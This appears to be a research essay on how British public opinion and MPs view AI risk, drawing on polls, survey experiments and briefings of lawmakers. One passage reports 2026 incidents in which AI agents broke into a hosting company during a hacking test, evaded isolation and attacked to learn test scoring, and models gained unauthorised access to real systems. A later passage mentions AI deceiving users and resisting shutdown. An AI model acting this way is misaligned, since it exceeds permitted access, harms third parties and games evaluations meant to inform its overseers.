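Ipsos did its August interviews before the warnings of September 2026, so concern about AI may have risen since. By November, inflation had caught up with immigration at the top of the list, each at 37%, according to Fakti's *Inflation equals immigration as the leading concern in the UK*, a Bulgarian news report on the poll. Inflation had gained 16 points since August, seven of them in the last month, as petrol and other prices rose. Voters notice higher petrol prices immediately but see little difference between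 a more capable AI model and the last one.

Trackers can miss worry about AI's effect on jobs, but they are much less likely to miss worry about superintelligence. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights argue that people meet AI inside the issues they already care about, such as automated hiring, pricing algorithms and the sorting of NHS appointments, and don't label it as AI. Somebody who fears losing their job to a chatbot may well answer "unemployment". The share of adults who told the ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, and AI could be one of the reasons, though the ONS didn't ask why. But nobody worried about losing control of AI would answer "housing" or "the NHS".

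### Why concern alone gives politicians little reason to act

One respondent to Public First's 2024 survey, a 55-year-old woman, wanted Britain to develop AI responsibly even if that let other countries take the lead. "I think the country has more important issues at the moment," she said. In a poll she would count as a supporter of caution, but AI would be unlikely to change how she votes.

Suppose an MP's constituency has 40,000 voters with the same priorities as Ipsos's sample. About 9,600 of them consider immigration the most important issue, and about 200 say the same of AI or technology. Many more would tell a pollster that they were concerned about AI, but the MP has no reason to expect them to switch parties over it. To act on AI, the MP would have to learn a difficult subject, take time away from the 9,600, and perhaps annoy ministers who want AI investment. Success would also be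 hard to show at an election, since voters can't see a disaster that a law prevented.

Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights believe that AI already affects votes. They found that 2024 Labour voters who had since left the party were markedly more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. But they concede that AI is not the only cause, and their figures don't establish that it is a cause at all. People who distrust institutions may be more likely to leave a governing party and also to fear a technology that large companies control. To show an effect on votes, a survey would have to follow the same people over time and find that those who worried about AI were later more likely to switch than others with similar views on prices, immigration and the government.

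A small group of voters could still change the result in a close seat if they all voted on AI and moved the same way. Some seats were decided by fewer than three percentage points in 2024, which would be under 1,200 votes in the imaginary constituency, so 3% of its voters would be enough. Nothing in the Ipsos figures suggests that they would vote this way, and most of the people who mentioned AI put another issue first.

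Low salience also leaves politicians freer to act on their own judgement. If few people base their vote on AI, an MP who becomes convinced of the danger loses little by saying so, and a prime minister can make it a theme of foreign policy with little political risk at home. Peers are freer still, because they don't face elections. But low salience also helps opponents of regulation, because a minister who drops a promised AI bill will hear few complaints from voters, while the companies it would regulate have strong reason to follow the issue closely.

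Events can quickly change the public's priorities. When the ONS added industrial action to its list of issues during the strikes of December 2022, 44% of adults called it important, but only 10% did by October 2026. No one in Ipsos's August sample mentioned a pandemic, though Covid dominated politics in 2020. An AI accident that hurt people in Britain could push AI up the list just as quickly, but voters might then ask for protection against similar accidents rather than limits on superintelligence.

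## What has changed public opinion

The best evidence that British opinion has shifted comes from a question YouGov asked in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of people choosing AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023, and nearly all of the rise came after February 2022. YouGov doesn't appear to have published a later result for the same question, so it is much harder to tell how far the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 changed people's minds.

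### The rise of 2022 and 2023

YouGov (2023) let people choose up to three causes of extinction from a list that included "robots/artificial intelligence". It also tracked whether people thought the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose AI as a likely cause of extinction | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Wanted contingency plans for AI threats | 27% | 44% | 64% |

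Repeating a question removes many of the problems that make separate polls hard to compare. If YouGov's panel always made the AI figure three points too high, the error would cancel out when the two results were compared. Chance could still affect the rise from 7% to 17%, but if each survey had about 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on that rise would be only about two points. AI was also the only danger chosen by a larger share of people in 2023 than in 2022, so people weren't simply choosing more answers.

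YouGov linked the rise to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and to a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Both came in the 15 months between the two surveys. The surveys can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the warnings, because someone unnerved by trying ChatGPT would look the same in the results as someone who had read that leading scientists feared extinction.

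In 2023, around one in ten people expected an extinction event in their lifetime, no more than the year before. Some people had evidently ranked AI higher among the possible causes without thinking extinction any more likely. Far more people still chose nuclear war (55%) than AI.

Support for contingency plans rose 17 points between 2016 and 2022, while the share choosing AI as a cause of extinction rose only two. Covid may have made people keener on contingency plans of every kind. Whatever the reason, many Britons wanted the government to prepare for dangerous AI before ChatGPT and the best-known warnings.

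Answers to another repeated YouGov question hardly changed during 2023, despite months of headlines about extinction. In spring, 17% of Britons said that their first thought about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, which YouGov published in the week of the Bletchley Park summit that autumn, put the figure at 18% and reported that about half still thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

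### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

The evidence for the next three years is less complete. Public First polled 2,000 UK adults about AI in 2023 and ran a similar survey in 2024. In the 2024 survey, people were more likely than not to expect AI to improve their own lives, the economy and society, and they most often reported feeling curious, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024). By April 2026, a King's College London poll found that more people disagreed than agreed that AI was positive for humanity. The two pollsters asked different questions, so it is impossible to tell how much opinion really changed.

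Worry about work has probably contributed a lot to the UK public's worsening opinion of AI. In July 2026, Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that UK adults increasingly believed AI's risks outweighed its benefits. It also found that worry about employment had risen by 13 points in a year, and that a third thought AI could put their own job at risk. Opinion of AI was therefore already getting worse before the best-known incidents and warnings of that year.

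YouGov asked about extinction again on 10 September 2026, in a one-question poll titled *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026). People had to say whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. The answers can't extend the series that stopped in 2023, which asked about the three most likely causes of extinction. A person could put AI among the three while thinking that nothing is likely to wipe out humanity, or call AI ending all human life realistic while thinking three other causes more likely. YouGov did report that month that Britons were increasingly worried about the impact of AI, but that is a much broader subject than extinction.

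### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

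At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during tests run by other organisations. It said that the testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards and that badly configured test environments had contributed, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. AISI separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. Although none of these incidents came near to threatening humanity, they gave the public real cases of AI systems doing harmful things that nobody had asked for, which the warnings of 2023 had lacked.

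The warnings from people inside the companies came in September:

- **6 September:** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". The date comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on a personal website.
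- **9 September:** Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that Coxon was right and gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported.
- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation.

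King Charles had also spoken about AI by late September, urging technology leaders at a summit in Ayrshire to make sure it serves humanity and the natural world, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. He described "existential dangers" from AI falling into the wrong hands, whereas Coxon and Hubinger feared losing control of the systems themselves. Many listeners probably thought all three were saying much the same thing.

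The public also had reasons to discount the warnings. Hubinger's figure was his own view, not Anthropic's, and he later said that the risk from existing models was low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has himself put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody giving such a number was "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted him on 9 September and noted that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had found that existing systems could not cause a loss of control.

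### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The simplest way to measure the effect of these events would be to ask people the same question before and after them. Suppose YouGov had asked on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, whether AI ending all human life was realistic, and the share saying "realistic" had risen by eight points when it asked again on 10 September. A slow trend could not explain much of a rise that fast, so that week's news would be the most likely cause. It would still be impossible to separate Hubinger's effect from Coxon's, or either from the effect of the coverage of Pachocki's essay. Part of the rise might also come from a change in who answered, because people worried about a news story may be more willing to take a poll about it.

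British pollsters published no such before-and-after results. YouGov asked its question the day after Hubinger's post, and Public First interviewed people for Politico on 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. The closest earlier British survey is YouGov's from December 2025, which found 75% of respondents concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but it took place nine months earlier and worded its question differently. In the meantime Britain had changed prime minister, fears about jobs had grown and AI had become more capable, so even an identical question would have measured the combined effect of these changes and the warnings.

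Without an earlier figure for comparison, it is easy to overestimate the effect of recent news. Days after Hubinger's post, Public First found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, described by SmarterArticles, 53% of 1,770 Americans had already said AI was somewhat or very likely to do so. Most of the American belief that Public First measured probably existed long before September, and the same may be true in Britain.

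Comparing people who were exposed to an event with similar people who were not can help show whether it changed opinion. No group of Britons missed the September news altogether, but American polling offers a useful comparison between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, a 20-point difference in the change. Better models were released to both groups and both could read about Hubinger, so neither development can explain the difference unless the groups reacted differently. Politics is a plausible reason. President Trump has opposed restrictions on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, has called on company heads to stop building machines that humans cannot control, according to Mondaq.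 If politics does explain the difference, conservatives probably heard the same warnings but did not become more concerned.

That result is evidence against the idea that enough alarming news will eventually persuade everybody. The result may not apply to Britain, where Politico found that unease about AI crosses party lines, but it could start to if one party made superintelligence its own cause.

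Nearly one in four Britons told Opinium in September that the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. Priya Minhas of Opinium took this as a sign that the debate was reaching the public. But people are not very reliable judges of their own motives, and many were already cutting back. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that 42% deliberately limited their use, largely because of privacy and security. The university published that figure on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Some of Opinium's respondents may therefore have credited the September headlines with a decision they had made months earlier.

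### Experiments with warnings

An experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group something different, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups have lived through the same events and otherwise differ only by chance, so if the group that read a warning ends up more concerned, the warning is the likely cause.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before they collected the data so that they could not later choose a hypothesis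 to fit the results.

Participants who had read about catastrophe were more concerned about it than the others were, but no less concerned about the harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. The experiment tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from those harms, as critics of the campaigns against superintelligence often claim. In general, participants worried much more about immediate risks than about existential ones. "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or,'" Gilardi told the University of Zurich.

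The study is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, but weaker evidence against a slight one, because a small drop in concern about present harms could fall within the margin of error. The three experiments had an average of 3,600 participants each. If one of them had split its participants into three equal groups and asked a yes-or-no question on which people were evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would have been about 4 points, so a real drop of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Pooling all three experiments would reduce the margin to about 2.3 points.

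Survey experiments can't test whether a focus on future dangers distracts institutions. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that when influential institutions set their agendas around such dangers, documented social and economic harms become harder to see. Voters can worry about both, but ministers have limited legislative time and research funders have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. The House of Lords committee that complained in 2024 about the government's narrow focus on AI safety was making the argument about institutions.

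The more useful result for campaigners is that reading headlines was enough to raise concern about catastrophe. This shows that opinion can move, but not how far the warnings of 2026 moved it. Everyone in the experimental group sees the headline, but many people in ordinary life miss it. Those who see it may also read a rebuttal the next day or hear a friend laugh at it. But a warning from an Anthropic scientist about his own employer's product could be more persuasive than an ordinary headline, and people may see it several times in a week.

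A warning can make its readers more concerned about extinction without causing a detectable change in national polls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning makes an extra 6% of its readers concerned, that 40% of adults read it, and that half of the effect remains after two months. National concern would then be 1.2 points higher (6 × 0.4 × 0.5), which a poll of 2,000 people with a margin of error of 2.2 points would probably fail to detect. A rise of 10 points, like the one YouGov recorded by 2023, would need a much stronger effect, a much larger audience or many warnings whose effects add up.

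### How long the effect lasts

There seems to be no published study in which researchers showed people warnings about AI and then questioned them again weeks or months later. This gap is serious because a campaign needs concern to last at least until Parliament votes.

Cost may be one reason. To measure an effect that has faded to two percentage points, researchers would need a margin of error no larger than that. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, this takes about 4,800 people in each of two groups. The total of 9,600 is nearly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments, and all of them would have to come back for the second interview. Asking people about their views before they see the warning would reduce the number needed, but it might alert them to the purpose of the study.

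*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. It suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, which AI capabilities may follow, and cannot relate the end of humanity to their own lives as they can the loss of a job. The paper, which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern rises more readily when the message is about work, relationships or mental health.

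This does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who measured concern, because a headline could make people more worried about extinction without getting them to write to an MP or join a march. But a message test can't show by itself why a movement failed to grow over several years. Campaigns about extinction have been small compared with those on climate change, so a lack of money and organisers could explain part of the weak response. The paper also predates the incidents of July 2026, which made the danger less abstract.

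Surveys from later in the autumn give only a rough idea of whether September's concern lasted. In late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that Britons were still worried about AI, especially about privacy and trust, and that half of them used it every week. People had much the same worries in June, when 77% of adults told the ONS that AI could harm them through the use of their personal data without consent, and 81% that it could make fake news harder to recognise. General concern about AI therefore persisted for at least six weeks after Hubinger's post, but it predated the post and was mostly about other issues, such as privacy and fake news.

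No British poll from November 2026 appears to have repeated the September question about AI ending all human life, so it is unknown whether belief in extinction held up. On 23 November, YouGov's *Which do you think is more likely to be better at accurately* (2026) asked people whether cancer specialists or an AI program would be better at spotting early breast cancer on a scan. Burnham's warning to MPs on 30 November shows that the subject was still under discussion in government, but a prime minister may keep discussing a danger long after most voters have stopped thinking about it.

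## What the public wants the government to do

Most Britons tell pollsters that they want stricter rules for AI. The level of support for pausing its development or banning superintelligence is less clear, because it varies greatly with the wording of the question and the other answers offered. People are also more divided when pollsters mention the possible drawbacks of caution.

### ControlAI's poll of January 2025

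ControlAI commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. In the survey, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, as Perrigo reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025). Only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists support for other measures:

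- Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI: 82%
- Monitoring of large computing clusters: 76%
- A ban on AI that could break out of its environment: 75%
- Making AISI a regulator: 74%
- Halting the quick development of superintelligence: 73%
- A licensing regime: 71%
- A ban on AI that could recursively improve itself: 63%

At least 27% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe but did not support outlawing smarter-than-human AI (87 − 60). Some of them may have been willing to accept superintelligence if someone could show it was safe. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, so a strict law requiring proof would keep such systems off the market, and in practice might not differ much from a ban. But it would apply only to release, so a company could still build a dangerous system and use it internally.

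In a similar earlier YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, the same share (60%) wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). The wording seems to have changed between the polls, so the matching figures are only weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

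Neither ControlAI's summary of the 2025 poll nor Perrigo's article includes the wording of the questions or any argument against the measures, so it is unclear whether respondents saw both sides. ControlAI does describe one comparison, between "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If YouGov used similar wording, the question favoured supervision, because it stated the purpose of supervision without mentioning its drawbacks or any advantage of the current approach.

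The summary also omits the share who opposed each measure. A ban that 60% support and 10% oppose is much safer for a politician to back than one that 60% support and 35% oppose, and the published figures are consistent with either.

### What changes when a campaign pays for the poll

YouGov recruited and weighted the sample, so ControlAI's involvement is unlikely to have made it less representative. A client has more influence over the choice of subjects, the wording of questions and which results to publicise. Every result in ControlAI's summary supports its position, and it released the figures a few days before an international AI summit in Paris, alongside a statement in which 16 British lawmakers called for laws on superintelligence.

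Organisations with other aims can also find majorities that suit them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, publicised a 2024 survey in which 56% of Britons thought policymakers should move cautiously before creating new AI laws, to avoid unintended consequences. This is compatible with ControlAI's 87%, because people can favour both safe products and careful lawmaking, and neither question, as reported, made them choose. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 43% would have agreed with both (87 + 56 − 100).

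One remedy is to give respondents both arguments. AIPI (2025), an American organisation that polls on AI policy, asked people whether they agreed more with those arguing for cybersecurity requirements or those arguing against. The result was 64% for, 15% against and 21% unsure, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. So people can still support AI rules when a question presents both sides, though security requirements are easier to support than a ban. Such questions can still be biased, since whoever writes the questionnaire also writes the opposing argument and can make it weak.

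The format of a survey question can affect the result as much as who pays for the survey. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, reported that 89% of the public supported an independent regulator, according to *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a repost of its announcement. In a 2024/25 survey by the same institute and the Alan Turing Institute, only 58% thought an independent regulator should be responsible, according to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*. The second survey probably asked who should ensure that AI is used safely, a question the two institutes had also asked in their previous survey. People answering that question could name somebody else, while people asked only whether they supported a regulator had little reason to say no.

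The two institutes' surveys also provide the best evidence of change. *How do people feel about AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023) reported that 62% of respondents in 2022 said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. By 2024/25 the figure was 72% of 3,513 UK residents, according to *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025). Reports often describe these figures as support for regulation, which slightly overstates them, because someone could find a law reassuring without thinking it worth Parliament's time. However, most people who would find a law reassuring presumably want it.

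ControlAI's figure of 9% for trust in technology chiefs is at the low end. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 44% trusted technology companies, but the questions differed, and many people who trust a company to make a decent product would not trust its boss to give impartial advice on regulating it. On 13 January 2025, three days before ControlAI's poll began, YouGov asked 5,697 British adults how favourably they viewed companies that create AI models. The text of YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) lists the percentages without labels, but if they are in the usual order, 18% were favourable and 40% unfavourable. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that by October 2026, three in five Britons said they weren't fans of the AI giants. Other polls therefore also found distrust, although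 ControlAI's question may have produced an unusually low figure.

In a survey for ICS.AI, a company that sells AI, 49% of respondents said Britain's priority should be trustworthy and well-regulated AI, while 24% chose developing AI at home and 20% chose affordability and effectiveness, according to Entrepreneur UK's *ICS.AI Calls for UK AI Leadership Charter*. Polls for campaigners, researchers and an AI vendor have therefore all found general support for regulation. The evidence of support for outlawing superintelligence depends much more on ControlAI's own polls, though Public First's 2024 finding that about half the public disliked the attempt to build it also suggests such support.

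### More rules, a pause or a complete stop

Opinium's poll for LBC in September 2026 found that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. It also found that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted to stop it altogether. LBC does not give the exact questions or the number of people interviewed.

If the last two figures come from a single question, 55% wanted at least a pause. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, Public First's poll for Politico in the same month found a similar share of Britons, 51%, in favour of a pause, the highest of the six countries.

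The 18% who chose a complete stop in Opinium's poll is far below the 60% who told YouGov they would outlaw smarter-than-human AI, but the two figures are compatible. Opinium also offered a pause, which twice as many people chose. Many of them might have backed a ban if the only alternative had been to let development continue. The proposals also differ, because a complete stop would end work on better versions of products people already use, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would prohibit something that does not exist. Campaigners or opponents could quote whichever figure suits them, but either one alone gives an incomplete account of what people want.

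Nearly one in four Britons told Opinium that the warnings had changed their use of AI, and the vast majority of them had cut down rather than stopped, according to LBC. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, around a third had cut down or stopped. Using AI less takes more effort than answering a survey, which suggests that the concern is more than a passing opinion. But it is weak evidence of support for regulation, since people can give up chatbots without seeing a need for a law, and regular users can still want one.

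On 19 February 2026, YouGov asked 4,668 British adults which statement about the development of AI came closest to their view. The text of YouGov's *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the results as 79%, 8% and 13% but does not show which statements they refer to. The 13% may be people who didn't know. Without the statements, the 79% is not evidence of support for any policy, because those respondents could, hypothetically, have agreed that AI needs careful regulation or only that it has both benefits and risks.

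### How firm the preferences are when caution has a cost

In the 2024 survey publicised by the Center for Data Innovation, 43% of Britons wanted AI to move responsibly at the expense of speed, and 39% wanted it to move fast to stay at the frontier, according to ITIF. The four-point lead is barely larger than sampling error could produce in a sample of about 2,000. Support for caution was therefore much weaker than a simple question about safety would suggest.

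More recent surveys show a clearer preference for caution. In April 2026 a majority of respondents supported close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. This is probably the fairest British test of that preference, because the question included a specific drawback of regulation and the university isn't campaigning for a bill.

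Public First's September poll asked about two other downsides of a pause. The first was the loss of future benefits. Respondents could choose to pause, on the grounds that AI was already good enough and pausing would reduce the risks, or to continue for "significant benefits". In Britain, 51% chose to pause. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that between 30.6% and 39.8% of people in each country chose to continue, so the lead for a pause in Britain was between 11 and 20 points. However, the option to pause combined two opinions, so someone who thought AI was far from good enough but too dangerous to improve had no obvious option to choose.

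The second drawback was falling behind other countries, which 53% of Britons would accept in return for safety, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian report on the poll. In the United States, nearly half of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 thought their country should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. Britons may mind falling behind less because British companies do not lead the field.

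The question is also worded as if Britain could make itself safer by slowing down, even if American and Chinese companies carried on. Some of the 53% might change their minds if a pollster pointed this out, and others might decide that Britain should seek an international agreement instead.

It is hard to test whether people would accept slower growth in return for slower AI development, because many do not expect AI to make them richer. A survey of more than 3,700 adults for the Tony Blair Institute found that 38% of Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity (Milmo, 2025, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*). The institute wants the government to persuade people of AI's benefits, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. People who think AI will take their jobs could see slower development as a gain.

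A harder test would ask whether people would still support a policy if it meant, for example, losing £200 a year in household income or waiting five years for a new cancer drug. Nobody knows how large the real losses would be, so the pollster would have to make up the figure, but asking about several amounts would show at what point support falls. None of the British questions described here did this.

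Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, argues that Britain need not choose between safety and growth. He told Perrigo that the country could adopt "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" covering only the most powerful models. The lawmakers' statement also distinguishes superintelligence from specialised AI that helps science and medicine. If Miotti is right, a question that makes people choose between safety and growth is misleading. But the distinction may be hard to maintain, because companies use the same general-purpose models for medical research, office work and writing software. A rule that stopped the most powerful model would also stop any useful work that only that model could do.

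### Why support need not change votes

People can sincerely support a policy and still vote for a party that ignores it. One reason is that voters give AI low priority. Another is that an issue affects which party people choose only if they see a difference between the parties on it.

Support for AI regulation is equally high among people with left-wing and right-wing views, according to NatCen's *BSA 42 artificial intelligence*, a chapter of its British Social Attitudes survey. This makes it easier to pass a law with support from several parties, but each party has less to gain from proposing one. If one party promises stricter rules, the others can do the same without upsetting many of their own supporters, so voters have no reason to switch parties. A party would benefit only if its rivals didn't match the promise and enough voters noticed.

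Voters also have to believe that a party would keep its promises on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article on an AP-NORC poll, reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, but that people have little confidence in either main party to manage it. Britons who feel the same way have little reason to change their vote over AI. Anyone who cared about Labour's unkept promise of binding regulation may also doubt the next promise.

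"More regulation" is also so vague that a government could deliver it without dealing with superintelligence. In the ICS.AI survey, 67% supported age limits on AI tools for under-16s. A minister who introduced such limits could truthfully say they had responded to public demand, and many of Opinium's 69% might be content. A bill to prohibit superintelligence, like Alex Sobel's, is much more specific, and people may never have considered what it would involve.

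*Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary in Social Europe, argues that a total ban would be "easy to demand and bad politics to run on", because people have taken up AI quickly and can see its uses. This is a good argument against banning all AI, but a weaker one against banning superintelligence, because people would keep the tools they already have. Opponents could still blame such a ban for the loss of future jobs or treatments.

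Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* gives a reason to think AI could matter more in elections. It describes a group of voters who lean towards Reform UK, rely on traditional media and hold stronger views on children's safety and national sovereignty, and claims that decision-makers are already thinking about them. These voters might well reward a party that restricted children's access to chatbots or reduced Britain's dependence on American technology. To test whether they would also reward a promise to ban superintelligence, researchers could describe two imaginary candidates to a large sample and vary at random whether one promised a ban. If the promise won a candidate more support even when the descriptions also covered prices, immigration and the NHS, that result would give MPs better reason to expect votes from it than a poll showing that 60% approve of a ban.

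## What MPs and peers understand

Nobody appears to have published a survey of MPs or peers about superintelligence. The best evidence of what they understand comes from a 2023 survey of MPs about AI in general, a campaigner's account of her meetings with lawmakers, and reports by parliamentary committees. Most lawmakers seem to have known little about the risk in 2024 and 2025, though some had heard the argument for it and thought it wrong.

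### Surveys of MPs

The most recent survey of MPs about AI seems to be one that YouGov ran for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023, and only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, gave more of the results:

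- 44% were optimistic about AI and 27% were pessimistic.
- 45% thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed.
- 60% put safety first when it came to introducing AI, and 14% put innovation and growth first.
- 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, while 69% had no confidence in them.

The 23% is about 25 MPs. They rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. An MP who felt well informed could have been thinking of jobs or fraud, without having heard that AI might escape human control.

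For a sample of 108, the usual formula gives the 23% a margin of error of 7.9 points. Because YouGov reached a sixth of all 650 MPs, the standard correction for a small population applies. Multiplying by √((650 − 108) ÷ 649) reduces the margin to about 7.3 points. A minority of MPs, somewhere between 16% and 30%, therefore felt they understood AI's implications.

The survey is also old. The Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction on 30 May 2023, the day before YouGov finished, so most of the 108 MPs surveyed had probably answered by then. Many of them have since left Parliament. YouGov's *Civic Future MP polling* (2025), a January 2025 poll on the training of new MPs, weighted its sample so that 58 of 108 had first won a seat in 2024. Most of today's MPs could not have taken part in the 2023 survey.

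YouGov and Savanta regularly poll MPs, so it would be easy to find out more. For *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), Savanta interviewed 100 MPs and 100 members of the devolved legislatures, and weighted the answers by party, region, age, length of service and how safe each seat was. Neither that poll nor YouGov's 2025 poll was about AI.

Politicians' use of AI is a poor substitute for such a survey, because a person can get a speech out of a chatbot without knowing anything about how it works. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* estimated in September 2026 that AI had drafted one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024, although more than half of MPs barely used it for speeches. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI* reported that researchers in Edinburgh and Sweden had found AI-assisted text in 243 of 4,200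 Westminster speeches, or just under 6%. In June, the Labour MP Steve Yemm asked colleagues whether society was being reshaped to serve technology companies, in a speech that a detection tool classified as entirely AI-written. He openly credits AI tools with helping to prepare his speeches, and he may still understand the technology very well.

### What lawmakers knew before ControlAI briefed them

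Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. In her LessWrong post *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), she estimated that 80–85% of those she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of them had occasionally used a chatbot for a simple task, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few followed the wider debate.

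García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in an update covering meetings up to February 2026, reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. The argument about loss of control makes little sense without this fact. Developers train a system on large amounts of data, and even experts cannot read off from the result what it has learned or why it behaves as it does, so they cannot simply find and delete a line of code that causes the deception.

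Some also assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, when a badly specified goal can be enough. Similarly, many respondents to Public First's 2024 survey thought a clever AI would need emotions. Others judged the technology by what they had seen of it. One member of staff told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones".

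García Martínez's estimate of 80–85% is an impression from conversations, since she didn't test anyone. She is also a campaigner, and the case for her briefings is stronger if lawmakers know less. She had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, but only 42% were with MPs or their staff, which is about 59 of 650 offices if she briefed each one once.

Everyone in her sample had agreed to a meeting, which could bias her estimate in either direction. She began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, and their colleagues may well have known less. She later wrote to others without an introduction, and those who had already heard and dismissed the argument had little reason to accept. She also notes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. Her account is therefore more reliable on what they didn't know, which their questions revealed,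 than on how many disagreed with her. The low self-ratings in the 2023 survey also suggest that she is broadly right about their knowledge.

### What committees have concluded

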